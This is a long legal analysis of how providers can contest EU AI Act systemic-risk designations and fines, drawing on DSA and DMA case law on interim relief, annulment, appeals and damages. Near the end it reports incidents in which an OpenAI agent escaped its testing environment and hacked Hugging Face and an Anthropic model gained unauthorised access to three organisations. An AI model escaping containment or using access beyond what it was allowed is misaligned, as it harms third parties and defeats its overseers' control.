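The Commission charges platforms designated under the DSA an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Each fee must be proportionate to the platform's number of monthly users. In November 2023, the Commission set TikTok's fee for that year. Companies had counted their users in different ways, and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission applied a common method to all of them, using data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It annexed the method to each fee decision.

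TikTok challenged its fee (Case T-58/24), and the General Court (2025) annulled the decision on 10 September 2025, a week after the Zalando judgment. Article 43(4) DSA requires the Commission to set the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act, but the delegated act it adopted listed possible sources of user data without explaining how to count users. The Commission put the method in an annex instead, which bypassed the national experts and the right of the Parliament and the Council to object. The court did not fault the use of a common method or outside data.

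The Commission argued that the annex only explained its reasoning. The court concluded from the annex's wording, content and length that it was a general document intended for all providers. The Commission also said that a method in a delegated act would need frequent updates and could expose business secrets, but the court accepted neither argument.

TikTok did not get its money back immediately. Article 264 TFEU allows the EU courts to maintain the effects of an act they annul. The court had found nothing wrong with TikTok's obligation to pay a fee, and immediate refunds to TikTok and other platforms could have left the Commission without the money for supervision. The court therefore maintained the decision's effects until the Commission corrected the fault, but for no more than 12 months after the judgment became final. The Commission had to put the counting method in a delegated act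 before it could set a new fee.

The missing counting method invalidated the Commission's decision in TikTok but not in Zalando, largely because two DSA articles are worded differently. The Commission "may" set a counting method for designations by delegated act, but it "shall" set the method for fees that way. Together, the judgments suggest that the Commission can designate platforms without a general counting method, but that it cannot introduce one by other means when the law requires a delegated act.

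### Rules set in guidelines

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models did not go through the procedure for delegated acts. A provider probably cannot have them annulled, but it may be able to raise a plea of illegality against them when it challenges a decision that applies them. The EU courts examined such a plea against the Commission's guidelines on fines in the litigation over a cartel of heating-pipe manufacturers, which ended in 2005 with Dansk Rørindustri (Case C-189/02 P). Those guidelines had legal effects because the Commission had committed itself to a general method and could not depart from it without good reason.

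The AI guidelines explain which computation counts towards the threshold and how to estimate it. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods by delegated act, so a provider could argue, as TikTok did, that the Commission used the wrong kind of act. This argument looks weak because Article 53(5) concerns the technical documentation that providers must keep and does not oblige the Commission to adopt anything. The court could also avoid the issue by deciding for itself what the Act means by computation used for training.

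A general benchmark rule would be more vulnerable to challenge. Suppose the AI Office announced that every model with at least 80 percent of a reference model's combined score has high-impact capabilities, and attached the formula to each designation. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act when necessary, so the formula would closely resemble the annex in TikTok. Fixed weights for the Annex XIII criteria would raise a similar problem, because Article 52(4) provides for specifying those criteria by delegated act.

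The Commission can reduce this risk by using benchmarks only as evidence about the individual model. Annex XIII already refers to benchmarks and evaluations, so the Commission does not need a delegated act to test a model and explain the results. But if it used different tests for similar models, providers could complain of unequal treatment. In TikTok, the court accepted equal treatment as a good reason for a common method. The more models the Commission designates, the more it will need such a method, and it would be safest to set that method out in a delegated act.

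A provider could win on this ground without proving that a properly adopted method would have produced a different result, since the court did not require TikTok to show that its fee would have been lower. But the court could keep the designation in effect while the Commission prepared a delegated act, especially if suddenly ending the Article 55 duties would endanger the public. The provider would have a better argument against this than TikTok had, because TikTok owed a fee in any event, whereas an unlawful method for classifying models would leave it uncertain whether the provider should have the extra duties at all.

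## Must the company comply during the case, and what does winning bring?

Suing does not suspend a designation, so the provider must carry out its Article 55 duties during the case, which usually takes more than two years. The EU courts can order a suspension, but the only platform known to have obtained one against a designation lost it on appeal six months later. If the provider wins its case, the court declares the designation void from the start, but the Commission may then designate the model again on better grounds. The provider is also unlikely to receive compensation.

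### The conditions for a suspension

Under Article 278 TFEU, challenging an EU act in court does not suspend it. The courts presume that EU acts are lawful and suspend them only exceptionally. They can also order other interim measures under Article 279. A provider that wants either form of relief must bring an action for annulment and apply for interim relief in a separate document. The President of the General Court normally decides the application, which fails unless the provider meets all of three conditions.

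The company first needs a prima facie case, meaning that at least one of its arguments looks serious. According to the EU General Court's *WebGroup Czech Republic v Commission* (2024), an argument is serious enough if it raises a complex legal question that the judge cannot answer after a quick examination. An AI provider should meet this test fairly easily, because no court has yet interpreted Article 51 of the AI Act or Annex XIII.

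Urgency is much harder to show. The provider must prove that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Losing money does not normally count, because the company can claim compensation later. The courts make exceptions in three situations:

- the loss threatens the company's survival, taking into account the resources of the group it belongs to;
- the company would lose a large market share, and legal or structural obstacles would stop it from winning a significant part of it back;
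- nobody could work out the size of the loss, typically because confidential information has become public.

The judge then weighs the company's interest in a suspension against the public interest in applying the decision immediately. As part of this, the judge considers whether annulling the decision later could still reverse its effects.

### ByteDance, Amazon and XVideos

ByteDance applied for a suspension in November 2023, two and a half months after the Commission designated it under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It objected to having to send the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users and to publish an overview, arguing that competitors would learn its strategy. It also claimed that limits on combining users' data would obstruct its plans for a new service, with a "potentially 'existential'" effect.

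The President of the General Court refused to suspend the designation on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown urgency. According to the EU General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the full description would go only to the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, whose staff must keep it confidential. ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave out business secrets. ByteDance had also referred to confidential information only in the abstract, without explaining what it was or what it was worth to a competitor.

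On 6 July 2023, Amazon asked the General Court to suspend its duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to publish a register of advertisements and to offer recommendations without profiling. It argued that the register would reveal its advertisers' strategies, drive sellers away and permanently reduce its market share. On 27 September, the President of the General Court suspended publication of the register, although Amazon still had to compile it. The President refused to suspend the duty on recommendations because Amazon had not shown that this duty would cause serious and irreparable harm.

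The Commission appealed, and the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside on 27 March 2024 because the Commission had not had a chance to answer one of Amazon's submissions. The Vice-President then decided the request afresh and found, in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), that Amazon had a prima facie case and had shown urgency. The register would probably disclose confidential information, and it would be impossible to identify everyone who had read it or to calculate the damage.

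Amazon lost on the balance of interests. Advertising brought in only 7 percent of its revenue, and nothing suggested that the register threatened its existence or long-term development. An annulment would still be useful to Amazon, because the register has to be updated continuously and Amazon could stop publishing new information. A suspension might have delayed the aims of the DSA for several years and given Amazon an advantage over other designated platforms, although the Commission had not claimed that it would defeat those aims permanently.

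WebGroup, the Czech operator of the pornography site XVideos, asked for a suspension of the same duty in March 2024. Advertising was its only source of income, and it feared advertisers would move to smaller sites that did not have to publish a register. The President of the General Court refused on 12 July 2024. WebGroup could not show that its survival was at stake, because it had supplied no figures on its group's finances. The judge again accepted that publishing confidential information would cause irreparable harm, but followed the Amazon order on the balance of interests. The Court of Justice dismissed WebGroup's appeal (Case C-620/24 P(R)) on 25 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed appeal against suspension* (2025).

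Aylo, the operator of Pornhub, also failed to get its DSA obligations suspended, both at first instance and on appeal. A&L Goodbody's *EU General Courts refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* concludes that an applicant effectively has to show that the final ruling would have no practical effect without interim measures.

The Commission has met that standard itself. After the General Court ordered it to reveal who had negotiated its contracts for COVID-19 vaccines, it appealed and asked for the order to be suspended. Agence Europe's *European Commission's obligation to disclose identities of team* reports that it won the suspension partly because disclosing the names would have made most of its appeal pointless. Once disclosed, the names could not become secret again, whereas Amazon could always stop updating its register.

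### Which AI Act duties could cause irreparable harm?

Most of the Article 55 duties require a provider to spend money, on evaluations, security and staff, and a judge would regard these costs as money the provider could claim back later. Only a small company could plausibly argue that the costs threatened its survival, and it would need to submit accounts for its whole group, including any large investor that controls it.

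Harm from disclosure is a more promising argument, but the AI Act mainly requires providers to give information to the authorities, such as reports of serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 78 obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets. ByteDance lost on almost the same point. The provider could argue that a leak of its security measures or training methods would be far more damaging than a leak about advertising, but it would have to show that a leak was likely. If it has signed the code of practice, it may also have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model, but it can remove sensitive commercial information from these, much as ByteDance could from its overview.

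The provider would have its best case for a suspension if the Commission decided to publish something the provider considers secret, such as the model's architecture or training methods, in the public version of the designation decision. Publication would destroy the secret, so a later annulment would come too late. In Pilkington (Case C-278/13 P(R)), decided in 2013, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice upheld an order that stopped the Commission from publishing cartel details that a glassmaker regarded as business secrets. Such a suspension would protect the secret but leave the Article 55 duties in force.

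A provider might also claim that the duties delay its next release. Suppose testing delays an upgrade by three months and customers move to a rival. The lost sales are financial harm, so the provider would have to show that it could not win the customers back. Amazon submitted an expert report suggesting that sellers who left might get used to another platform, but the report did not assess how likely this was. An AI provider would have a stronger case with evidence of long contracts or high switching costs.

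Even with such evidence, the balance of interests would probably favour the Commission. Amazon lost over a delay in publishing advertisements, and a delay in testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks should weigh more heavily. Some of the harm could also be permanent, because a provider that released the model's parameters for download during a suspension could not recall the copies. The provider might reply that its model had been on the market for a year without these duties and had done no damage, so a further delay would only preserve the existing situation. A similar argument failed in the Amazon case because a suspension would have treated Amazon differently from its competitors.

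If the Commission later ordered the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, that would be a separate decision, which the provider could challenge and ask the court to suspend. The provider would have a better chance of showing urgency than with the designation, because the order would have more immediate effects.

If a court suspended the Commission's rejection of a provider's rebuttal, the model would stay in the systemic-risk class and the provider would keep its duties, because those come from the Act itself. The provider would have to ask the judge to treat the model as exempt for the time being, which would come close to making the decision in the Commission's place. EU judges have long been unwilling to do this.

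ByteDance had six months to comply under the DMA, and its application took less than three months to decide. WebGroup had four months under the DSA, but its application took longer than that to decide. On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a provider designated under Article 52(4) has to comply as soon as it learns of the decision. The provider should therefore apply immediately and also ask for a provisional order. Amazon obtained one 22 days after applying, and the order lasted until the President had ruled on the application.

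### How long a case takes

The table gives the time between designation and the General Court's judgment in six cases. Technius lost the most recent one, over the designation of its site Stripchat (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*).

| Company | Law | Designation | Judgment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | DMA | 5 September 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 10 months |
| Zalando | DSA | 25 April 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 28 months |
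| Amazon | DSA | 25 April 2023 | 19 November 2025 | 31 months |
| Meta | DMA | 5 September 2023 | 3 June 2026 | 33 months |
| Technius | DSA | 20 December 2023 | 14 October 2026 | 34 months |
| Apple | DMA | 5 September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 months |

ByteDance's case was faster because the General Court agreed to use its expedited procedure. The court gave judgment eight months after ByteDance brought its action, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company must request this procedure when it files its application. If the court agrees, it gives the case priority and usually allows only one round of written arguments. It can agree without finding that the applicant faces irreparable harm. ByteDance failed to obtain a suspension but still got a quick judgment, as Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Dismisses TikTok's Request for Interim Measures* notes.

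An AI provider should seriously consider making the same request, but it would have to keep its case short. The procedure suits a dispute about what "equivalent" means in Article 51 or about a failure to hear the provider. It is much less suitable for a dispute over hundreds of pages of confidential test results, and the court might refuse the request. The provider could improve its chances by dropping its weaker technical arguments, but it normally could not bring them back later.

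Companies release new AI models much faster than the court decides these cases. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by November, according to its announcements. If the Commission designated a model on 12 January 2027 and the case took as long as the five ordinary ones in the table, the judgment would come between May and November 2029. At one release every five months, the provider would have replaced the model about six times by then. With an expedited procedure as fast as ByteDance's, the judgment would come in November 2027, after about two releases.

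### A case about a superseded model

The designation may still matter when the judgment arrives, because in the Commission's view it also covers upgrades built on the same pre-training run. An annulment would then help the provider with the version it was selling at that point. A successor trained from scratch would need its own classification, and a judgment on the old model would not change its status.

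Even if the provider has withdrawn the old model, it can still have an interest in a ruling on the period when the duties applied, as the Technius case shows. It could also argue that the Commission is likely to repeat its mistake. In Wunenburger (Case C-362/05 P), a 2007 dispute over an appointment at the Commission, the Court of Justice accepted that an applicant can keep an interest in a case to prevent an unlawful act from recurring. That argument would work well if the Commission had used a questionable benchmark method that it planned to apply to the next model, but badly if the dispute was about one miscounted set of business users.

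Such a ruling has less commercial value. Desmarais and Hajdari described Meta's win over Marketplace as largely procedural, because the designation had already ended. A provider that mainly wants to end its duties may do so sooner by requesting reassessment after six months, which it can do while its court case continues. If the reassessment succeeds, the court case would concern only the past.

### What annulment does

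Article 264 TFEU lets the court declare the designation void. Legally, the decision then never existed, so a provider designated under Article 52(4) never had the extra duties that came with it. The court can also annul part of a decision if the rest can stand without it, as it did with Meta's designation. If one decision covers two models, the provider could win on one and lose on the other.

A provider that challenged a rejected rebuttal gains less from winning. Suppose its model took 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the court annuls the rejection because the Commission did not explain it properly. The model is still above the compute threshold, so it stays in the systemic-risk class and the duties continue. The provider gets only a new decision on its rebuttal. The same problem can arise after a designation for failure to notify. The provider is free of these duties if the court finds that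 the training compute was below the threshold, but if the court annuls the designation for a procedural fault, the model may still belong to the class by law.

Article 266 TFEU requires the Commission to take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. It must respect the court's reasoning as well as the result, but the court does not tell it what to decide next. The Commission can usually resume the procedure at the point where it went wrong. If it had failed to hear the provider, it could send the provider its findings, wait for comments and designate the model again within a few months. If the court had rejected its interpretation of Article 51, the Commission would need different grounds to designate the model again.

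A new designation under Article 52(4) would normally apply only from the day the provider learned of it, and the Commission could rarely backdate it. It would probably also have to reflect the facts when it was made. That requirement could help the provider more than the judgment itself, because a model that was nearly the best in early 2027 will probably be far behind by 2029. The Commission would then struggle to show equivalent capabilities. It could more easily rely on the model's reach, since an older and cheaper model may have gained business users.

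Winning on the form of a decision can change very little in practice. TikTok and Meta both persuaded the General Court to annul the decisions setting their DSA supervisory fees for 2023. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). They kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. Peers notes that the Commission has appealed both judgments. The 12 months cannot begin until those appeals are over. TikTok, Meta and Google have brought new cases about their fees for 2024.

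### Appeals

Either side has two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A provider could argue that the General Court misread Annex XIII, applied the wrong standard of review or failed to answer one of the provider's arguments. It could not ask the Court of Justice to reassess the benchmark results unless the General Court had clearly distorted the evidence. If the appeal succeeds, the Court of Justice can decide the case itself or send it back to the General Court, which takes longer.

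An appeal does not suspend the judgment either, so a provider that loses in the General Court has to keep complying while it appeals. If it wins in the General Court, the annulment of an individual designation takes effect immediately, even if the Commission appeals. The Commission could ask for the judgment to be suspended, as it did in the case about the vaccine negotiators, and public safety would be a serious argument in its favour. The annulment of a regulation, however, takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. A delegated act that lowered the compute threshold would probably count as a regulation for this purpose, so a provider that overturned it might have to wait.

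An appeal can add more than two years to a case. ByteDance got its first judgment within a year of being designated, but the Court of Justice had still not decided its appeal in early December 2026, 39 months after the designation.

### Compensation

Article 340 TFEU makes the EU liable for damage caused by its institutions, but an annulment is not enough by itself to win compensation. The claimant has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. The Court of Justice set out this test in Bergaderm (Case C-352/98 P) in 2000. Where an institution has wide discretion, a breach is sufficiently serious only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion.

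The case of UPS, the American parcel company, shows how demanding the test is. In 2013 the Commission blocked UPS from buying TNT, a Dutch rival. The General Court annulled that decision in 2017 because the Commission had relied on a version of an economic model that it had never shown to UPS. By then another competitor, FedEx, had bought TNT. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. In 2022 the General Court found that the Commission had seriously breached UPS's rights of defence, but it dismissed the claim because UPS had not proved that the breach caused it to lose the deal. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2023.

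The Commission would commit a similar breach if it based a designation on tests that it kept from the provider. To get damages, the provider would have to prove that the Commission would not have designated the model after a proper hearing. That is much harder than getting the designation annulled, which only requires showing that the hearing might have made a difference. A provider that won because the Commission gave inadequate reasons would have an even weaker claim, since EU courts do not award damages for that fault alone.

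The amount of the loss would also be hard to prove. Large developers already test and secure their models, partly because they have promised to, so the provider could claim only the extra cost of the designation. If customers had left because they disliked the "systemic risk" label, the Commission would argue that the customers' own choices had caused the loss. A provider whose rebuttal was rejected would first have to show that the Commission should have accepted it, because the provider's duties come from the Act until the Commission accepts a rebuttal.

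The refusals of interim relief look rather harsh, because judges decline to suspend a decision on the ground that the company can claim its financial losses later, and such claims rarely succeed. According to the WebGroup order, uncertainty about a future damages claim does not make a loss irreparable, because interim proceedings exist to protect the effect of the final judgment, not to replace a claim for damages. A provider should therefore budget for full compliance throughout the case and assume that it will never recover the cost.

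## What if the company waits and contests a fine instead?

A provider that misses the deadline for challenging a designation and is later fined can still argue that it did not break the rules or that the fine is too high. It probably can no longer argue that the Commission was wrong to designate its model. A provider whose model entered the systemic-risk class automatically is better placed to dispute the classification, because it never had a decision to challenge. Waiting is risky for both, since the fine can be very large and the Commission can order a model off the market before imposing one.

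### From questions to fines

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. The current wording is on the European Commission's pages for *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the provider "shall supply" the information.

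Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model if the provider's answers are insufficient to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, it can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the testing.

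Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules of the Act, fails to answer an information request properly, ignores a measure requested under Article 93, or refuses access to the model. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made,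 including under a code of practice.

### Which steps can the provider challenge separately?

The table applies the test from IBM v Commission, under which a company can challenge only a measure that changes its legal position. The ratings are estimates, because no court has yet ruled on these powers.

| Step | Does an action for annulment look admissible? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | No | Very high |
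| Information request, Article 91 | Probably | Low |
| Decision demanding access to a model, Article 92 | Yes | High |
| Requested measure, Article 93 | Yes | High |
| Interim measures | Yes | Very high |
| Opening of proceedings | No | High |
| Preliminary findings | No | Very high |
| Decision to disclose a provider's secrets | Yes | High |
| Fine | Yes | Very high |

Recital 169 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, provides for judicial review of "all decisions taken by the Commission". It leaves open whether a "request" is a decision, but a request under Article 93 almost certainly is, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it.

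Information requests are harder to classify. EU competition law has two kinds. A company may decline to answer a simple request, so it cannot challenge one, but it must answer a request made by formal decision and can ask the courts to annul that decision. In HeidelbergCement (Case C-247/14 P), the Court of Justice annulled such a decision in 2016 because the Commission had explained the purpose of the request too vaguely.

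Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple and binding requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information". The Commission could argue that this heading shows they were not binding. But judges look at substance, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. On the wording of the Act, the provider has the better argument that the requests were binding, though it would be unwise to withhold its answers while a court decides.

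These steps may also give a provider an early chance to dispute its model's status. If the Commission demands access to investigate systemic risks, its power to do so depends on the model being in the systemic-risk class. A provider whose model entered the class by law could comply to avoid a fine and still ask the General Court to annul the demand, arguing that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission could avoid the issue by basing its demand on the other ground in Article 92, which covers every general-purpose model.

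### What judges can do with a fine

When a provider challenges a designation, the court can only annul the decision, in whole or in part, or leave it in place. The court has more power over a fine, because Article 101(5) gives it "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase the amount. For example, judges who think €90 million is too much for a short breach can lower the fine to €40 million without sending the case back to the Commission.

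The judges' power to change a fine covers only its amount. In Galp Energía España (Case C-603/13 P), decided in 2016, the Court of Justice held that judges cannot use it to change the Commission's findings about the infringement. They review those findings as closely as they would a designation. If they annul a finding, they can then adjust the fine.

The provider must still explain what is wrong with the amount, because judges do not recalculate every fine on their own initiative. Suing also carries a small risk that the court will raise the fine. In 2007 the Court of First Instance slightly increased BASF's fine for its part in a cartel over an animal feed additive.

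### A designation that nobody challenged

A designation becomes final when the time limit for challenging it expires. If the provider later contested a fine, it could not use a plea of illegality to challenge the designation, because that plea works only against general rules.

The Court of Justice took a strict view of late challenges in Commission v Belgium (Case 156/77, 1978). Belgium had not challenged a Commission decision about aid to its national railway. When the Commission sued it for failing to comply, Belgium argued that the decision was unlawful. The Court held that this argument came too late. The TWD rule protects final decisions in national courts for the same reason.

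Suppose the Commission designates a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2027. The provider thinks the decision is wrong but does not sue, and in 2029 the Commission fines it €40 million for inadequate testing. The provider can argue that its tests were state of the art, that it was not negligent, that the Commission did not hear it properly, or that the fine is disproportionate. It probably can't argue that the model was never equivalent to the most advanced ones. The same should apply to a provider that did not challenge the rejection of its rebuttal.

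Waiting makes one argument easier. After the Apple judgment, a provider that challenges its designation probably can't challenge an individual duty in the same case. A fine for breaching Article 55 would be directly connected with that article, so a provider contesting the fine could argue that the duty itself is unlawful. But the provider can still challenge the designation first, for example by suing over the designation in 2027 and over the fine in 2029.

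If the provider wins its case against an Article 52(4) designation, the fine for breaching Article 55 loses its basis, but the provider should still challenge the fine separately and on time. In AssiDomän Kraft (Case C-310/97 P), some wood pulp producers had paid their cartel fines without suing, while others sued and won. The Court of Justice held in 1999 that the Commission did not have to reconsider the fines of those that had not sued.

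### A model in the class without any decision

The rule on final decisions should not apply to a model that entered the class through the compute presumption, because no decision existed that could become final. A letter from the AI Office stating that the model is in the class would not change this, since the provider could not have challenged the letter.

To fine the provider for breaching Article 55, the Commission would have to show that the article applied. The provider could answer that training the model took 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, and judges would check that figure in full. It could also raise a plea of illegality against the threshold, because the fine would depend on it. If either argument succeeded, the Commission could not use the presumption of high-impact capabilities to show that Article 55 applied, and would have to prove those capabilities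 another way.

It is less clear whether the provider could accept the compute figure but argue for the first time in court that its model is too weak to present systemic risks. The Commission would object that Article 52(2) requires providers to make any such arguments with the notification, and that they should not be able to save them for court. The provider could rely on the presumption of innocence under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and argue that missing a chance to file a rebuttal does not prove a breach. A court might well side with the Commission, because otherwise providers would have little reason to use the rebuttal procedure. But even a late argument about capabilities could help reduce the fine, since a breach involving a weak model is less serious.

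The provider's own documents may be the main obstacle. If it notified the Commission that the model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to explain why it now considers that figure wrong. If the model had passed that threshold and the provider did not notify the Commission, it could also be fined for failing to notify.

A provider with no decision to challenge therefore has more to argue in a case about a fine than a designated provider that missed the deadline to challenge its designation. But bringing that case involves a large risk. If the provider complies for years with duties it considers inapplicable, there may never be a fine to contest. Otherwise, it must ignore those duties and hope that the judges agree with it.

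### How the Commission prepares a fine

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may be no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, but the provider can ask for an extension before the deadline.

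Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file. It receives every document the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance may see the full file, and they may not share its contents with the provider. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider or another company in the same markets within three years of the end of the investigation.

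This arrangement protects rivals' test results, but it can make mistakes harder to find. The engineers who know the model best may not see the unredacted evaluation, so the provider needs outside experts who can spot a faulty comparison without consulting those engineers. After getting access, the experts have one week to request a version of a document that they can show to the provider, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

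The provider may also want to keep its secrets from other companies. If the Commission decides to disclose information over the provider's objection, it must wait at least a week after notifying the provider of the decision. The provider would have to apply to the General Court for a suspension within that week.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Information requests, requests for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart the period, up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission sent an information request in March 2030, it could impose a fine until March 2035. Time does not count while a case about the decision is pending in court.

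#### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A breach need only appear likely at first sight (a prima facie finding), but the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

The regulation does not provide for a hearing before such an order. To claim one, the provider could rely on the Charter and, if it applies, Article 94 of the AI Act. In urgent cases, though, Article 94 lets the Commission act first and hear the provider afterwards.

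The provider could also argue that the Commission could not give itself the power to order interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention such measures, and the Commission based the regulation only on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which concern arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings. In Parliament v Commission (Case C-65/13, 2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but not supplement or amend it. TikTok won a similar argument about its supervisory fee.

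The Commission has a good answer in Camera Care (Case 792/79 R). In that 1980 case, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to order interim measures in competition cases, even though the governing regulation did not mention them, because the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Commission could add that Article 93 already lets it request the withdrawal of a model. The outcome is uncertain, but the provider's argument is serious enough to support an application for a suspension.

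### X.AI Holdings v Commission

No provider has yet challenged a fine under Article 101. The closest pending case is under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which also gives the courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists breaches including a misleading "blue checkmark" for paying users and an inadequate register of advertisements.

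Two X companies, X.AI Holdings, and Elon Musk brought three actions on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. If the Commission notified them of its decision on the day it was made, that was the last day they could sue.

According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings asks the General Court in Case T-120/26 to annul the whole decision. If the court refuses, the company asks it to annul the decision as far as it is addressed to X.AI Holdings, and failing that, to annul the fines in full or in part. Pleading in this order lets a company contest its liability while keeping the chance of a smaller fine.

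Three of the company's eight pleas concern who is liable. It claims that the Commission never addressed a designation to it, that it is not the "provider" of X, and that the Commission wrongly treated it, Musk and two other companies as a single economic entity. In another plea, it alleges that the Commission did not properly notify it of the objections, relied on evidence the company had not seen, and denied it full access to the file. In three more, it disputes the Commission's reading of the DSA's rules on deceptive design, advertising registers and data for researchers. In the last, it challenges the fine itself, arguing in part that the alleged infringement was of a new kind and that the fine covered a period before X.AI Holdings existed.

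X.AI Holdings argues in these pleas that the designation did not bind it, because a decision binds only its addressees. It does not claim that X had too few users to be designated. An AI company could use the same argument about addressees if the Commission designated a model in a decision addressed to one subsidiary and later fined the parent. The Commission can reduce that risk by addressing the designation to every company it might want to hold responsible. The General Court had not ruled on X.AI Holdings' action by early December 2026.

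### Enforcement up to December 2026

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool. It turns to its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (reported in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

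The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

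Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

If the Commission eventually fined either company, the dispute might have little to do with whether its models are in the systemic-risk class. Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research activities, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to either incident. The Commission could answer that the Article 55 duties apply even before a model's release, and that a provider must assess the risks of its own internal research.

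OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the Hugging Face incident, which it disclosed in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. The Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the underlying fault, such as a poor risk assessment, continued after 2 August.

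## What does this route show about accountability under the AI Act?

The EU courts are the only bodies outside the Commission that can overturn a systemic-risk designation, and they act only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. This protects providers against a careless designation but does little when the Commission fails to designate a model it should have, because the people exposed to that model can rarely bring the question to court.

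### The Commission's combined roles

The Commission proposed the AI Act and now interprets, updates and enforces its chapter on general-purpose models. It writes the guidelines and can change the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. It also appoints the scientific panel, rules on rebuttals, designates and tests models, and investigates and fines their providers. The AI Board, in which each member state has a representative, could in theory act as a counterweight, but Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that its tasks are limited to advice and coordination.

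The AI Office does most of this work from inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, call the Office a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in practice but no legal independence. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) write in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the department's management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. The Office must also support the rapid development of trustworthy AI and the EU's competitiveness, so it promotes the industry it supervises.

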